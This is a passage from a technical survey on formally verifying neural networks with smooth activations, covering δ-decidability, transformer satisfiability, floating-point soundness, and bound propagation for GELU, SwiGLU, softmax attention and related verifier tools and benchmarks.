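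The function σ(x) + σ(−x) equals 1 for every x, so it never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic can't prove this bound on the range from −1 to 1. On a piece of width w, it gives an upper bound that exceeds 1 by up to w/4, and splitting the range further shrinks the excess but never removes it. Substituting u = eˣ proves the bound algebraically, because the sum becomes u/(1 + u) + 1/(1 + u) = 1. A complete verifier would have to recognize every such exact equality, and Schanuel's conjecture would help with that.

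If we only ask for a proof that the sum never exceeds 1.001, then 500 pieces of width 0.004 are enough. This is the idea behind δ-decidability. One picks a tolerance δ, a positive rational number, and the algorithm returns one of two answers:

- no input violates the property;
- some input violates it once every constraint is loosened by δ.

The first answer is exact, while the second can be a false alarm only when the network comes within the tolerance of a violation. This suits safety checks because the verifier stays sound and is incomplete only in a thin band around the threshold, whose width the user chooses.

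Ivanov and colleagues showed that reachability, the question of which outputs a network can produce, is δ-decidable for sigmoid networks of any depth. The sigmoid solves the differential equation y′ = y(1 − y), so they could turn a network into a system that existing tools for differential equations can analyse. They used one of these tools to prove that a small trained controller drives an underpowered car up a hill.

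The approach also works for functions other than the exponential. Hankala and colleagues considered all functions for which an algorithm can compute guaranteed bounds as tight as one likes. If a formula with such functions contains only strict inequalities and has a solution, exhaustive search finds one. For the exponential, the question of whether exact equations are harder is again equivalent to Tarski's problem. The error function also has computable bounds, so questions about exact GELU can be answered with a tolerance, even though its exact theory is unsettled.

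Verifying networks with curved activations to within a tolerance is no harder in the worst case than verifying ReLU networks exactly. Isac and colleagues cite a result that reachability with a tolerance is NP-complete for every activation with bounded slope, and exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete. They extended the result to any property made of linear inequalities by adding neurons that evaluate the property. For example, y₁ and y₂ are both non-negative exactly when −ReLU(−y₁) − ReLU(−y₂) ≥ 0. Their tolerance applies only to the output of the enlarged network, and they left open how it relates to a tolerance on every neuron.

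### Transformers and texts of any length

So far the number of inputs was fixed. A transformer accepts texts of different lengths, and if the length has no limit, some questions have no algorithm at all. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether any text exists that makes a given transformer encoder output 1. An encoder reads a whole text and returns a result, without generating further text. They proved the problem undecidable under four assumptions:

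- Attention uses hardmax, which shares all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score.
- A ReLU network processes each attention score before the hardmax.
- The encoding of position i contains both i and the sum of all numbers up to i.
- Texts can have any length.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle. One must fill a triangle with tiles from a given set, following rules about which tiles may be neighbours. The rows have one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on, and the first and last tiles are fixed. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles and rules whether a correct triangle exists. A text can list the tiles row by row. The encoder's first two layers use the position sums to work out each tile's row and column. In the third layer, separate attention heads find the previous tile, the next tile and the tile below, and small ReLU networks check the rules. The fourth layer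 collects the results, so the encoder outputs 1 exactly for the correct triangles. The proof still holds if the number of bits per value grows only logarithmically with the text length.

Sälzer and colleagues left the softmax case open, and later work has mostly settled it. A 2026 theorem cited in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) shows that the problem is undecidable for softmax transformers with two layers, even without position encodings. The one-layer case is still open. The theorem fits an earlier result in *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) that transformers can test any polynomial condition on how often each symbol occurs. These counts are whole numbers, so deciding whether a suitable text exists includes deciding whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution.

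The problem's difficulty depends on the exact form of attention. If each head picks a single position, the problem is decidable but complete for exponential space, according to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025). *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with relative position encodings can carry out any computation if they can write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. If the chain has no length limit, deciding whether a model ever reaches a given output is therefore as hard as the halting problem, which is undecidable.

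A deployed model has a maximum text length and stores numbers in a fixed number of bits. Either restriction makes the problem decidable. With a maximum length, one can in principle try every text, although with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. With a fixed number of bits, Sälzer and colleagues showed that a sufficiently long text contains stretches that can be cut without changing the result, at least if the position encoding is periodic. Therefore, if any text makes the encoder output 1, some text of at most exponential length does too. For general position encodings, the problem is still NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time.

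### From real numbers to floating-point code

Computers store numbers in formats such as 32-bit floating point, which has about four billion values. A network run on a computer therefore has finitely many possible inputs, and every question about its outputs on them is decidable, whatever the activation. Tarski's problem doesn't arise, but verification is no easier in practice. Isac and colleagues note that verifying networks that use low-precision integer arithmetic is PSPACE-hard for properties stated in terms of bits, which is probably harder than the idealized ReLU problem.

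Rounding also means that the code computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. In floating point, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), so the result depends on the order of additions. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, doesn't fix that order, and the same file can give different outputs on different hardware. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that such differences are large enough to invalidate many proofs over the real numbers.

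Manino and colleagues wrote down 57 properties that activation functions should have, such as never decreasing, staying below a certain line or being symmetric. The functions include exact GELU and the gated product x·σ(y). They tested each property by brute force on 32-bit values, and 44 of the 57 held. Of 58 similar properties of library functions such as the exponential, square root and error function, 42 held.

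One failure concerns SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which always increases over the real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic,

- x = 15 gives exactly 0.9375;
- x = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994.

The larger input gives the smaller output because of rounding in the denominator. Floating-point numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it. Adding 1 to the second input should give 16.00000286, but this is halfway between two representable numbers, and the computer rounds it up to 16.00000381. The denominator is then too large, which makes the quotient too small. The error is tiny, but a proof that relies on SoftSign being increasing doesn't hold for this code.

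One could instead verify the code itself. Manino and colleagues ran eight established software verifiers on 912 small C programs, allowing 15 minutes per program. They knew the correct verdict for most of the programs, either by construction or by brute force. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3% and none on the rest.

| Programs | Number | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
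|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers with 2 to 10 inputs | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Small networks built for the test | 380 | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| Networks from VNN-COMP | 331 | 0–3% | 0% |

CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. All of its errors were false alarms, as were those of two other tools. PeSCo declared ten faulty programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake. Many false alarms involved calls to the standard mathematical library, whose exact results the C language leaves to each implementation. Supplying source code for those functions removed nearly all of CBMC's wrong verdicts on the affected programs but hardly changed the number of correct ones. ESBMC made no errors, but on one family of networks it solved only 16 of 108 problems, mostly those with layers four neurons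 wide. At present, then, networks of useful size are too large for the tools that model rounding, and the tools that can handle them mostly ignore it. Checking a model in exact fractions avoids rounding in the proof, but only suits small models built for it.

Rounding also affects VNN-COMP, because its properties are exact statements while the tools and the reference program compute in floating point. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, one proving the original property and the other refuting a loosened version. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must lie exactly in the allowed set, and the organizers recompute the output with a fixed version of the reference program. If the output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool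 still gets its points, but the result can't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference program also rounds.

### Proofs of false statements

Wrong verdicts can come from ordinary programming errors as well as from rounding. These errors can go unnoticed for a long time because a claimed proof, unlike a counterexample, usually comes with nothing to check. The claim stands unless another tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, but they turned out to be unsound because of the way it used an external solver.

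Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for this kind of error. They trained networks to misclassify inputs chosen in advance and to resist attack everywhere else nearby. Because these goals conflict, they made the planted errors as slight as possible, and in each training step they also reused attacks from earlier steps. They then discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger attack could find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations, some of them small vision transformers. The test also includes ordinary problems so that developers can't assume every property is false. It exposed bugs in three leading tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The 2025 competition included a ReLU-only version in which, as Kaulen and colleagues explain, every property is false, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug.

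*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared verifiers on a sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons that classifies handwritten digits. On 100 test images, a 2022 paper had reported 96 robustness proofs with Marabou, while no other method in the comparison proved more than 62. A standard attack changes the network's answer on eight of those images, so at most 92 of the properties can be true and at least four of the Marabou proofs are false.

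## Bounding GELU and SwiGLU

To prove a property to within a tolerance, a verifier needs guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a box of inputs. For curved activations, most verifiers compute these bounds with linear bound propagation, the method that the fast ReLU verifiers use. It encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines, then combines the lines into a bound on the output.

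### A chord and a tangent

Suppose a neuron's input lies between −1 and 1. GELU bends upwards on this range, so its chord, the straight line joining the two ends of the curve, lies above it, and every tangent lies below it. The ends are GELU(−1) = −0.159 and GELU(1) = 0.841, and the tangent at zero has slope 1/2, which gives

x/2 ≤ GELU(x) ≤ x/2 + 0.341

For ReLU on the same range, x/2 is also a valid lower line, but the chord is x/2 + 0.5. The chord's largest gap from the function, at x = 0, is therefore 0.5 for ReLU and 0.341 for GELU, because GELU rounds off the corner. Splitting the range at 0 removes the gap for ReLU, which is linear on each half, but not for GELU, which is still curved.

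| Pieces of the range −1 to 1 | Largest gap, ReLU | Largest gap, GELU |
|---|---|---|
| one | 0.5 | 0.341 |
| two, split at 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| four, of equal width | 0 | 0.023 |

A short calculus argument gives the general rule. Take a smooth function f on a range from ℓ to u of width w, and a point x inside it. Subtract from f the chord and a multiple K·(t − ℓ)(t − u), with K chosen so that the result is zero at t = x. It is also zero at both ends, and a smooth function with three zeros has a second derivative that vanishes somewhere between them. At that point, ξ, f″(ξ) = 2K, so

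f(x) − chord(x) = ½·f″(ξ)·(x − ℓ)(x − u)

The product (x − ℓ)(u − x) is largest at the midpoint of the range, where it equals w²/4. The gap is therefore at most M·w²/8, where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative on the range. For GELU, the second derivative is φ(x)(2 − x²), where φ is the standard normal density. This derivative peaks at 0.798 when x = 0, so the gap is at most about w²/10. For Swish, the peak is 0.5, so the gap is at most w²/16.

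ReLU is linear on either side of its corner, so splitting there removes the error. Splitting GELU at any point leaves two curved pieces, so some error remains. Each time the width of a piece is halved, the bound on its error falls by a factor of four, but it never reaches zero.

### Carrying the lines through a network

The three-neuron function from the ReLU example becomes, with GELU,

g(x) = GELU(x + 1) − 2 GELU(x) + GELU(x − 1), for −2 ≤ x ≤ 2

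Its maximum is 2Φ(1) − 1, about 0.683, at x = 0. To find an upper bound, a verifier first works out each neuron's input range: −1 to 3, −2 to 2 and −3 to 1. It then needs an upper line for the first and third neurons and a lower line for the middle one, which enters with a minus sign:

- GELU(x + 1) ≤ 0.7887x + 1.4186
- GELU(x) ≥ 0.5x
- GELU(x − 1) ≤ 0.2113x + 0.4186

Adding the first and third lines and subtracting twice the second cancels x and leaves g(x) ≤ 1.837. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4.18. The lines give a tighter bound because each is a function of x, so when the first term is large, the amount subtracted is large too.

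Deeper networks require more rounds of substitution. Shi and colleagues describe the procedure for a lower bound, which starts at the output and works backwards. At each stage the verifier has an inequality

output ≥ A·z + c

where z is the vector of values at some layer. If z is the output of activation functions, the verifier replaces each component by its lower line where its coefficient in A is positive and by its upper line where the coefficient is negative. If z is the output of a linear layer, the verifier substitutes the layer's formula, which adds no error. Eventually z is the input x itself. On the perturbation ball of radius ε around x₀, when the ball is a box, the smallest possible value is

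A·x₀ − ε(|A₁| + … + |A_d|) + c

because the worst input moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its coefficient. The lines for a neuron depend on its input range, so the verifier first has to bound that input as if it were an output of the network. The total work therefore grows with the square of the number of layers.

Ordinary bound propagation is also looser when the allowed changes form a round ball, limited in their total length, because it builds its lines for the box around that ball. With n inputs, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the center as the edge of the ball. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on an image classifier with 2.47 million parameters. α-CROWN, a bound propagation method, certified 2.5% of the images, while multiplying together the largest stretching factor of each layer certified 47.5%. A correction that adds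 one parameter per layer raised the figure for bound propagation to 63.5%. The correction is derived for ReLU, so GELU networks would need a new one.

### Splitting without a last step

Cutting the range of x into equal pieces and choosing the best lines on each gives the following upper bounds for the three-neuron function.

| Pieces | Bound with ReLU | Bound with GELU | Excess over the GELU maximum |
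|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.837 | 1.155 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.806 | 0.123 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.684 | 0.001 |

The ReLU bound is exact after one split, but no finite number of pieces makes the GELU bound exact. Halving the width of each piece shrinks the GELU bound's error by a factor that approaches four. Proving that the function stays below 0.7 takes eight pieces, and below 0.683 takes 32. The function also never exceeds 2Φ(1) − 1, but this method can't prove it.

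Splitting is therefore complete only up to a tolerance. It proves, in finite time, any property that holds with a strict margin on a bounded box. In the example, the excess is at most w²/2, so proving a property with margin μ takes pieces about √μ wide. With d inputs to split, the number of pieces grows like (1/√μ)ᵈ. A ReLU network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ cases regardless of the margin, but for GELU the worst-case number of pieces grows without limit as the margin shrinks.

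Linear bounds still need far fewer pieces than interval arithmetic to prove a property to within a tolerance. Interval arithmetic needed 500 pieces to show that σ(x) + σ(−x) stays below 1.001 for x between −1 and 1. Eight pieces are enough if one term is bounded by a chord and the other by a parallel tangent, because the error then shrinks with w² rather than w, where w is the width of a piece.

Splitting also works where mixed-integer programming does not, because finitely many linear inequalities and binary variables can describe ReLU exactly but not a curve. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compared the two approaches on 12 problems in which a neural network controls a vehicle or another physical system. Two mixed-integer tools supported only four, mainly because they require ReLU controllers. A new branch-and-bound tool, CLIPPER, supported all 12 and solved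 ten, certifying six of the eight specifications that hold and computing the reachable states for the four that fail.

### Finding better lines

A chord can pass below GELU, because GELU stops curving upwards at √2 and curves slightly downwards after that. On the range from 1 to 3, the chord is at 1.919 when x = 2, but GELU is at 1.954, so a verifier that used the chord as an upper bound there would be unsound. Shi and colleagues use the chord as the upper line only when the range contains zero, where it is safe. The lower line can then be any tangent whose point of contact lies between two limits, which the verifier finds by binary search. The verifier tunes the point of contact to improve the final bound, much as α-CROWN tunes the slope of its lower line for ReLU. On ranges to one side of zero, GELU changes curvature once, like the sigmoid, and needs the same treatment as S-shaped functions.

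Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, avoid such case distinctions by choosing the slope m first and then shifting the line until it is safe:

b(m) = largest value of f(x) − m·x on the range

The line m·x + b(m) lies above f for any slope m, so an optimizer can vary m and the bound stays sound. The offset b(m) is the largest value of f(x) − m·x on the range, which occurs at an endpoint or where f′(x) = m. For GELU on the range from 1 to 3, slope 1.1 gives the upper line 1.1x − 0.244. The points where GELU or Swish has a given slope have no convenient formula, so the tool SLiR first encloses the curve between two piecewise linear functions with guaranteed error. It builds this enclosure once, then shifts lines against the two functions.

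The tests of SLiR used small convolutional image classifiers, with 100 images each. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 1/255 for colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Neither tool split any neurons.

| Network | Proved by α-CROWN | Proved by SLiR | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GELU | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| MNIST, Swish | 47 | 76 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 14 | 21 | 60 |
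| CIFAR-10, Swish | 5 | 23 | 61 |

The difference is much larger for Swish, probably because α-CROWN has hand-designed linear bounds for GELU but builds Swish from simpler operations. Bounding x and σ(x) separately ignores that σ(x) depends on x. On the range from −1 to 1, σ(x) lies between 0.269 and 0.731, so separate bounds allow the impossible pairs (−1, 0.731) and (1, 0.269), whose products are −0.731 and 0.269. The true pair at x = 0, (0, 0.5), is halfway between them, so a linear lower bound on the product can be at most the average of those two products there, −0.231. Bounding Swish directly with its tangent at x = 0 gives the true value at that point, 0.

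For the sigmoid, Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, found a formula for the best line of a given slope. The sigmoid's slope at x is 1/(2 + 2cosh x), so a line of slope α touches the curve where cosh x = 1/(2α) − 1. If t is the positive solution, the upper line is

αx + σ(t) − αt

and the lower line uses −t in place of t. A verifier can then rotate the line around the curve during optimization, within limits set by the neuron's range, and the line always touches the curve. A neuron may need an upper line at one step and a lower line at the next, because the coefficients in front of it change sign as other slopes move, so the algorithm checks the signs at every step.

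Even the tightest lines around a single neuron leave a gap, so better lines can tighten the bounds only so far. Kern and colleagues' exact variant finds the best offset for every slope. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 500 neurons, it proved 33 properties after optimization, the same number as α-CROWN. With tanh, it proved 21 and α-CROWN proved 20. Once both tools tune their slopes, most of the remaining improvement has to come from splitting.

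### GenBaB

Branch and bound for ReLU only requires choosing which neuron to split, because the split point is always zero. For a curved activation such as GELU, it also requires choosing the split point. GenBaB (Shi et al.) makes both choices and works for any nonlinear operation that has linear bounds. It is part of α,β-CROWN, the VNN-COMP winner.

GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating the output bound that each split would give. A split changes only the bounding lines of the functions that directly follow the neuron, so GenBaB recomputes those lines for both halves and works the inequality back to the split neuron. Continuing layer by layer would take too long for every candidate. Instead, GenBaB substitutes the upper and lower bounds that it stored for each neuron during the initial verification, which are linear functions of the network's input. An older rule designed for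 ReLU stops at the layer before the neuron and drops the remaining linear terms.

The best split point depends only on the function and the range, so GenBaB computes it in advance. For each range on a fine grid between −5 and 5, it finds the split that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. The resulting lookup table takes 82 seconds to build for the GELU models and about 4 MB to store. The midpoint is often a poor choice. On the range from −1 to 3, splitting at the midpoint, 1, leaves a chord gap of 0.341 on the left piece, while splitting at 0 keeps both gaps at or below 0.169.

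Restricting a neuron to part of its range also rules out some inputs to the network. The verifier accounts for this by adding each restriction to the inequality with an adjustable multiplier, as earlier work did for ReLU.

Shi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks and allowed changes of 1/255 per pixel. They removed every image that plain CROWN could certify or for which an attack succeeded, then kept up to 100 of the rest. They limited each proof to 300 seconds on one older graphics card. The simple splitting in the table below uses the older rule and always splits in the middle.

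| GELU network (layers × neurons) | Without splitting | Simple splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 82 |
| 4 × 200 | 33 | 54 | 65 |
| 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 39 |

These counts are out of 100 hard cases, so they understate how many ordinary images the tool can certify. On the largest network, which has at most 2,000 hidden neurons and roughly two million weights, GenBaB's careful choices did no better than simple ones within the time limit. The other activations show a similar pattern. For four-layer sigmoid networks, the count rose from 28 to 58 with 100 neurons per layer but only from 16 to 24 with 500.

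Larger perturbations quickly reduce the benefit. On 4 × 100 GELU networks, splitting raised the count from 39 to 65 at 2/255 but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255. Wider input boxes give wider ranges at every neuron, and the error of each chord grows with the square of the width. But size alone doesn't determine the benefit. On a small convolutional GELU network with shortcut connections, GenBaB raised the count from 24 to 74.

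### SwiGLU as a product

One unit of a SwiGLU layer computes Swish(a)·b, where a and b are different linear functions of the layer's input. A verifier can bound Swish(a) between lines, but b also varies, so the verifier needs planes above and below the product. Their error grows with the product of the widths of the ranges of a and b. Splitting the range of a in half halves the error, while splitting both ranges in half quarters it but creates four cases.

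Far from zero, GELU is almost straight, so a neuron whose input lies between 5 and 6 has a chord gap below 0.00001 and behaves like a stable ReLU neuron. A SwiGLU unit with an open gate never does, because of the multiplication. When a and b both equal x, for example, the unit computes x²σ(x), which is close to x² for large x and has a chord gap of 0.24 on the same range. The unit is nearly constant only when the gate is firmly closed, with a far below zero.

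Replacing Swish with ReLU wouldn't restore exact splitting. When a ReGLU gate is open, the unit computes the product a·b, which is still curved, and a bilinear layer computes that product for every input.

SwiGLU's bounds also depend more heavily on the size of the inputs than GELU's do. GELU's slope never exceeds 1.13, so a GELU layer can stretch differences between inputs only by a fixed factor. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, points out that SwiGLU has no such limit over all inputs, although it has one on every bounded set. In a transformer, the preceding RMSNorm layer keeps the inputs in a bounded set. Its output before the gain has length at most √d, where d is the number of components, and this limits a and b. DeepSeek-V4's clamps also limit the unit's slope to at most about 11 in a and 10 in b. These limits guarantee finite bounds, but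 the bounds may still be far too loose to prove anything.

GenBaB has the components needed to verify networks with SwiGLU. It can tune the planes that bound a product and look up split points for functions of two inputs, using a coarser grid and a table of about 800 MB. Its closest test was on LSTMs, an older kind of sequence network that multiplies sigmoids by other varying quantities. On two small CIFAR-10 models with 32 and 64 hidden neurons, splitting raised the number of proofs out of 100 from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14. The improvement was much smaller than for GELU, which suggests that gated products are hard to verify even in tiny networks.

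As of December 2026, there appears to be no published verifier result for a complete network with SwiGLU layers. The nearest work on language models is *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* by Ladner and Althoff (2026). They used a verifier to bound the difference between one feed-forward layer and a more readable substitute trained to imitate it. Their main results are for GPT-2, which uses GELU, but their models include Llama 3.2 1B, which uses SwiGLU. For the verifier's input, they took the vectors that reworded sentences produce at a given layer and used the smallest convex set containing them. They didn't carry a set of input texts through the preceding layers because, they write, verifiers don't yet scale to the full model. A bound over such a set is a certificate for that layer, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the model's answers.

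Small models of a related kind do have certificates from input to output. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied Mamba and similar layers, which contain RMSNorm, Swish and products of input-dependent quantities. Such a layer updates each component of its state by

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where aₜ lies between 0 and 1 and the layer computes both aₜ and uₜ from the text. If a always lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and u between 0.9 and 1.1, their interval for h settles at 1.69 to 2.75, while the true long-run range is 1.8 to 2.75. Once h is inside the interval it stays there, so the bound holds for a text of any length. They proved that, given the intervals for a and u, the best interval update adds no error from one step to the next. The looseness comes from computing those intervals, which involves the normalization, the Swish functions and the products.

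The models had to be trained specifically for certification to produce useful certificates. On one task, small models with a simplified gate kept most of their certificates under long perturbed contexts, with over 80% accuracy on normal inputs. Mamba itself had less than 78% accuracy on normal inputs in two of three training runs.

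## Bounding softmax attention and normalization layers

An attention head multiplies pairs of input-dependent quantities, as a SwiGLU unit does, and between these multiplications it takes exponentials and divides by their sum. Linear bound propagation can handle a head because each of these operations has linear bounds that a verifier can compute quickly. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used these bounds to build what was, to their knowledge, the first verifier for transformers.

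Their certificates are sound but become very loose after a few layers. Attention is hard to verify because of its products, though better softmax bounds do help. In complete networks, the normalization layers add a separate problem.

### Products of queries and keys

An attention score is a sum of products qk, one for each component of the query and the key. Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. Then 1 + q, 1 + k, 1 − q and 1 − k are all non-negative, and so is the product of any two of them. Multiplying out (1 + q)(1 + k) ≥ 0 and (1 − q)(1 − k) ≥ 0 gives two planes below qk:

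- qk ≥ −q − k − 1
- qk ≥ q + k − 1

Multiplying out (1 + q)(1 − k) ≥ 0 and (1 − q)(1 + k) ≥ 0 gives two planes above it:

- qk ≤ q − k + 1
- qk ≤ k − q + 1

The same argument works for any ranges. Each plane touches the product along two edges of the rectangle of possible pairs (q, k). Its error is largest at the corner opposite those edges, where it equals the product of the two ranges' widths, or 4 in this example. Shi and colleagues proved that no other plane has a smaller average error over the rectangle. The two lower planes have the same average error, so Shi and colleagues used the first.

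In a transformer, the query and the key often depend on the same input. In the simplest case both equal x, so their product is x², which is never negative. The first lower plane becomes −2x − 1, which gives a lower bound of −3 at x = 1. The second becomes 2x − 1, which gives −3 at x = −1. Averaging the two planes gives a constant lower bound of −1. Interval arithmetic also gives −1, so either plane alone gives a looser bound than even interval arithmetic.

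No plane can give a lower bound above −1. A plane that stays below qk on the whole square is at most −1 at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it is also at most −1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), which is the case x = 0. The remaining error comes from pairs such as q = 1 and k = −1, which the verifier must include although no x produces them.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, built a verifier called BuFFeT around such mixtures. At each point, the better lower bound is the larger of the two planes L₁ and L₂, which one can write with a ReLU:

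max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁)

This expression isn't linear, but replacing ReLU(z) with CROWN's lower line αz, where α lies between 0 and 1, gives

(1 − α)L₁ + αL₂

so every α yields a sound plane, and α = 0 is the choice that Shi and colleagues made in 2020. BuFFeT has two versions. The fast one sets α to 0 or 1 for each product, depending on whether L₂ − L₁ reaches further below zero or above it. In the example this difference runs from −4 to 4, so the rule has no preference, and either choice gives −3. The slow version tunes every α by gradient descent to improve the final bound, and in the example the best value is α = 1/2.

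The tests covered 1,400 tasks, 140 for each of ten models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. In each task, the vector of one word could move by a distance ε, and the verifier searched for the largest ε at which it could still prove that the model's answer would not change. On models with one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as the 2020 method. On models with six layers, its slow version certified an ε up to 3.6 times as large, and its fast version up to 1.8 times. On TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers, the largest ratio was about 2.7. These are best cases, but the slow version did worse than the 2020 method on only one task. The gain probably grows with depth because loose bounds on the scores in one layer widen every range in the next.

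On the six-layer models trained on film reviews, the slow version took about 16 minutes per task, the fast version 13 seconds, and the 2020 method 11 seconds. Liu and colleagues used the 2020 method as their baseline and didn't compare BuFFeT with α,β-CROWN, which can also tune the planes around a product, so it isn't clear how much BuFFeT improves on the best existing tool.

Splitting reduces the error further. If the verifier splits the range of q at 0 and leaves k alone, the best mixture of planes for the half with x ≥ 0 gives a lower bound of −1/3. Splitting both ranges gives the exact answer, 0. GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method of Shi and colleagues, supports such splits in vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image. Each component of a query is multiplied once for every token the head attends to, so splitting its range tightens the bounds on many products at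 once. GenBaB therefore chooses a value to split rather than an operation, and picks the split point that minimizes the total gap over all the functions that use the value.

Attention involves far too many products to split them all. When GPT-2 Small processes a text of 20 tokens, each head computes 13,440 products of query and key components and another 13,440 products of attention weights and value components. Across the model's 144 heads, that makes about 3.9 million products.

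### Softmax and the weighted average

The 2020 method bounds softmax in steps. Each exponential lies below its chord and above any of its tangents. The sum of the exponentials is the denominator, so its lower bound must be positive. A tangent to eˢ at the point d is positive at the lower end ℓ of the range only if d < ℓ + 1, so on wide ranges the verifier must use a rather flat tangent. The method then bounds the reciprocal of the sum with another chord and tangent, and multiplies it by the exponential in the numerator, using the planes that bound products.

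This last step loses information because the numerator also appears in the denominator. DeepT, a 2021 verifier by Bonaert and colleagues, avoids the extra product by dividing through first:

a₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + … + exp(sₙ − s₁))

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the strengths of both linear methods and then derives tighter, curved bounds. One keeps the sum of exponentials exact and replaces only the reciprocal with a chord. For another, the paper writes the weight as e⁻ᴸ, where L is the logarithm of the sum, and replaces only the outer exponential with a chord. A verifier that needs linear bounds can take a tangent to the curved bound, so it linearizes once at the end instead of at every step.

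The difference is large even with two tokens. Suppose their scores differ by at most 2, so the first token's weight lies between 0.119 and 0.881. When the scores are equal, the weight is 0.5 and the upper bounds have the following values.

| Upper bound on the weight | Value at equal scores |
|---|---|
| Linear bounds at each step | 0.912 |
| Constant (largest possible weight) | 0.881 |
| Chord for the reciprocal only | 0.790 |
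| Chord for the outer exponential only | 0.665 |
| Best possible straight line | 0.527 |

The step-by-step bound is looser than a constant bound because its tangent to the exponential falls to zero at the lower end of the range. The verifier's lower bound on the denominator is therefore 1, while the true minimum is 1.135.

Wei and colleagues tested the new bounds inside CROWN on image classifiers with attention layers. On a medium-sized network for handwritten digits, with changes of up to 5/256 per pixel, the share of certified images rose from 30% to 71.6%. On the largest of the three networks, it rose from 13% to 41.2%. The bounds made little difference on a transformer that classifies film reviews, where the certified share rose from 26.4% to 28.2% at the largest perturbation. Softmax seems to contribute much more of the error in some networks than in others.

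The final step of attention takes a weighted average of the values, which again involves products, and the verifier's bounds may not preserve the fact that the weights sum to 1. If both tokens in the example have the value 1, the output is exactly 1 whatever the weights. Bounding the two weights separately gives an output range of 0.238 to 1.762. Unlike the 2020 method, DeepT explicitly constrains the weights to sum to 1.

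Carrying an inequality backwards through an attention layer also takes a lot of computation, because every output depends on every position it attends to, which creates terms for all pairs of positions. Shi and colleagues instead carried linear bounds forwards through attention and backwards through the other layers. On small models trained on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, this took 26 seconds instead of 140 and gave nearly the same bounds.

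The tightness of the certificates can be judged against the Euclidean distance from a word to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the model's answer, which no certified radius can exceed. On Yelp, the average certified radius was 48% of this limit with one layer, 14% with two and 7% with three. Interval arithmetic gave far smaller radii, below one billionth with three layers. The certified radii also gave useful information about the model. In a set of film reviews, every word has a sentiment score from 0 (neutral) to 2 (very positive or very negative). Over 100 sentences, the word with the largest radius, relative to the length of its vector, scored 0.01 on average, and the word with the smallest scored 0.57. Choosing the words by their gradients separated them less well, with averages of 0.40 and 0.47.

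### What makes attention hard

A bound can be loose because nobody has found a better one or because no fast method can do better. Ataei studied which of these applies to a single attention head and found that softmax alone is easy to bound. Suppose each score can vary independently within a range and the values are fixed. To maximize the output, one sorts the tokens from highest to lowest value, sets the first few scores to their upper ends and the rest to their lower ends, and tries every cutoff, which gives only n + 1 candidates for n tokens. With values 3, 1 and 0 and scores between −1 and 1, the maximum is 2.47, reached by raising only the first score. Raising the first two gives 1.87.

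Small changes in the scores also cause only small changes in the softmax weights. Ataei proved that the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most half the spread of the score changes, which is the largest change minus the smallest. For example, if no two scores move by more than 0.1 relative to each other, the weights change by at most 0.05 in total, regardless of the number of tokens.

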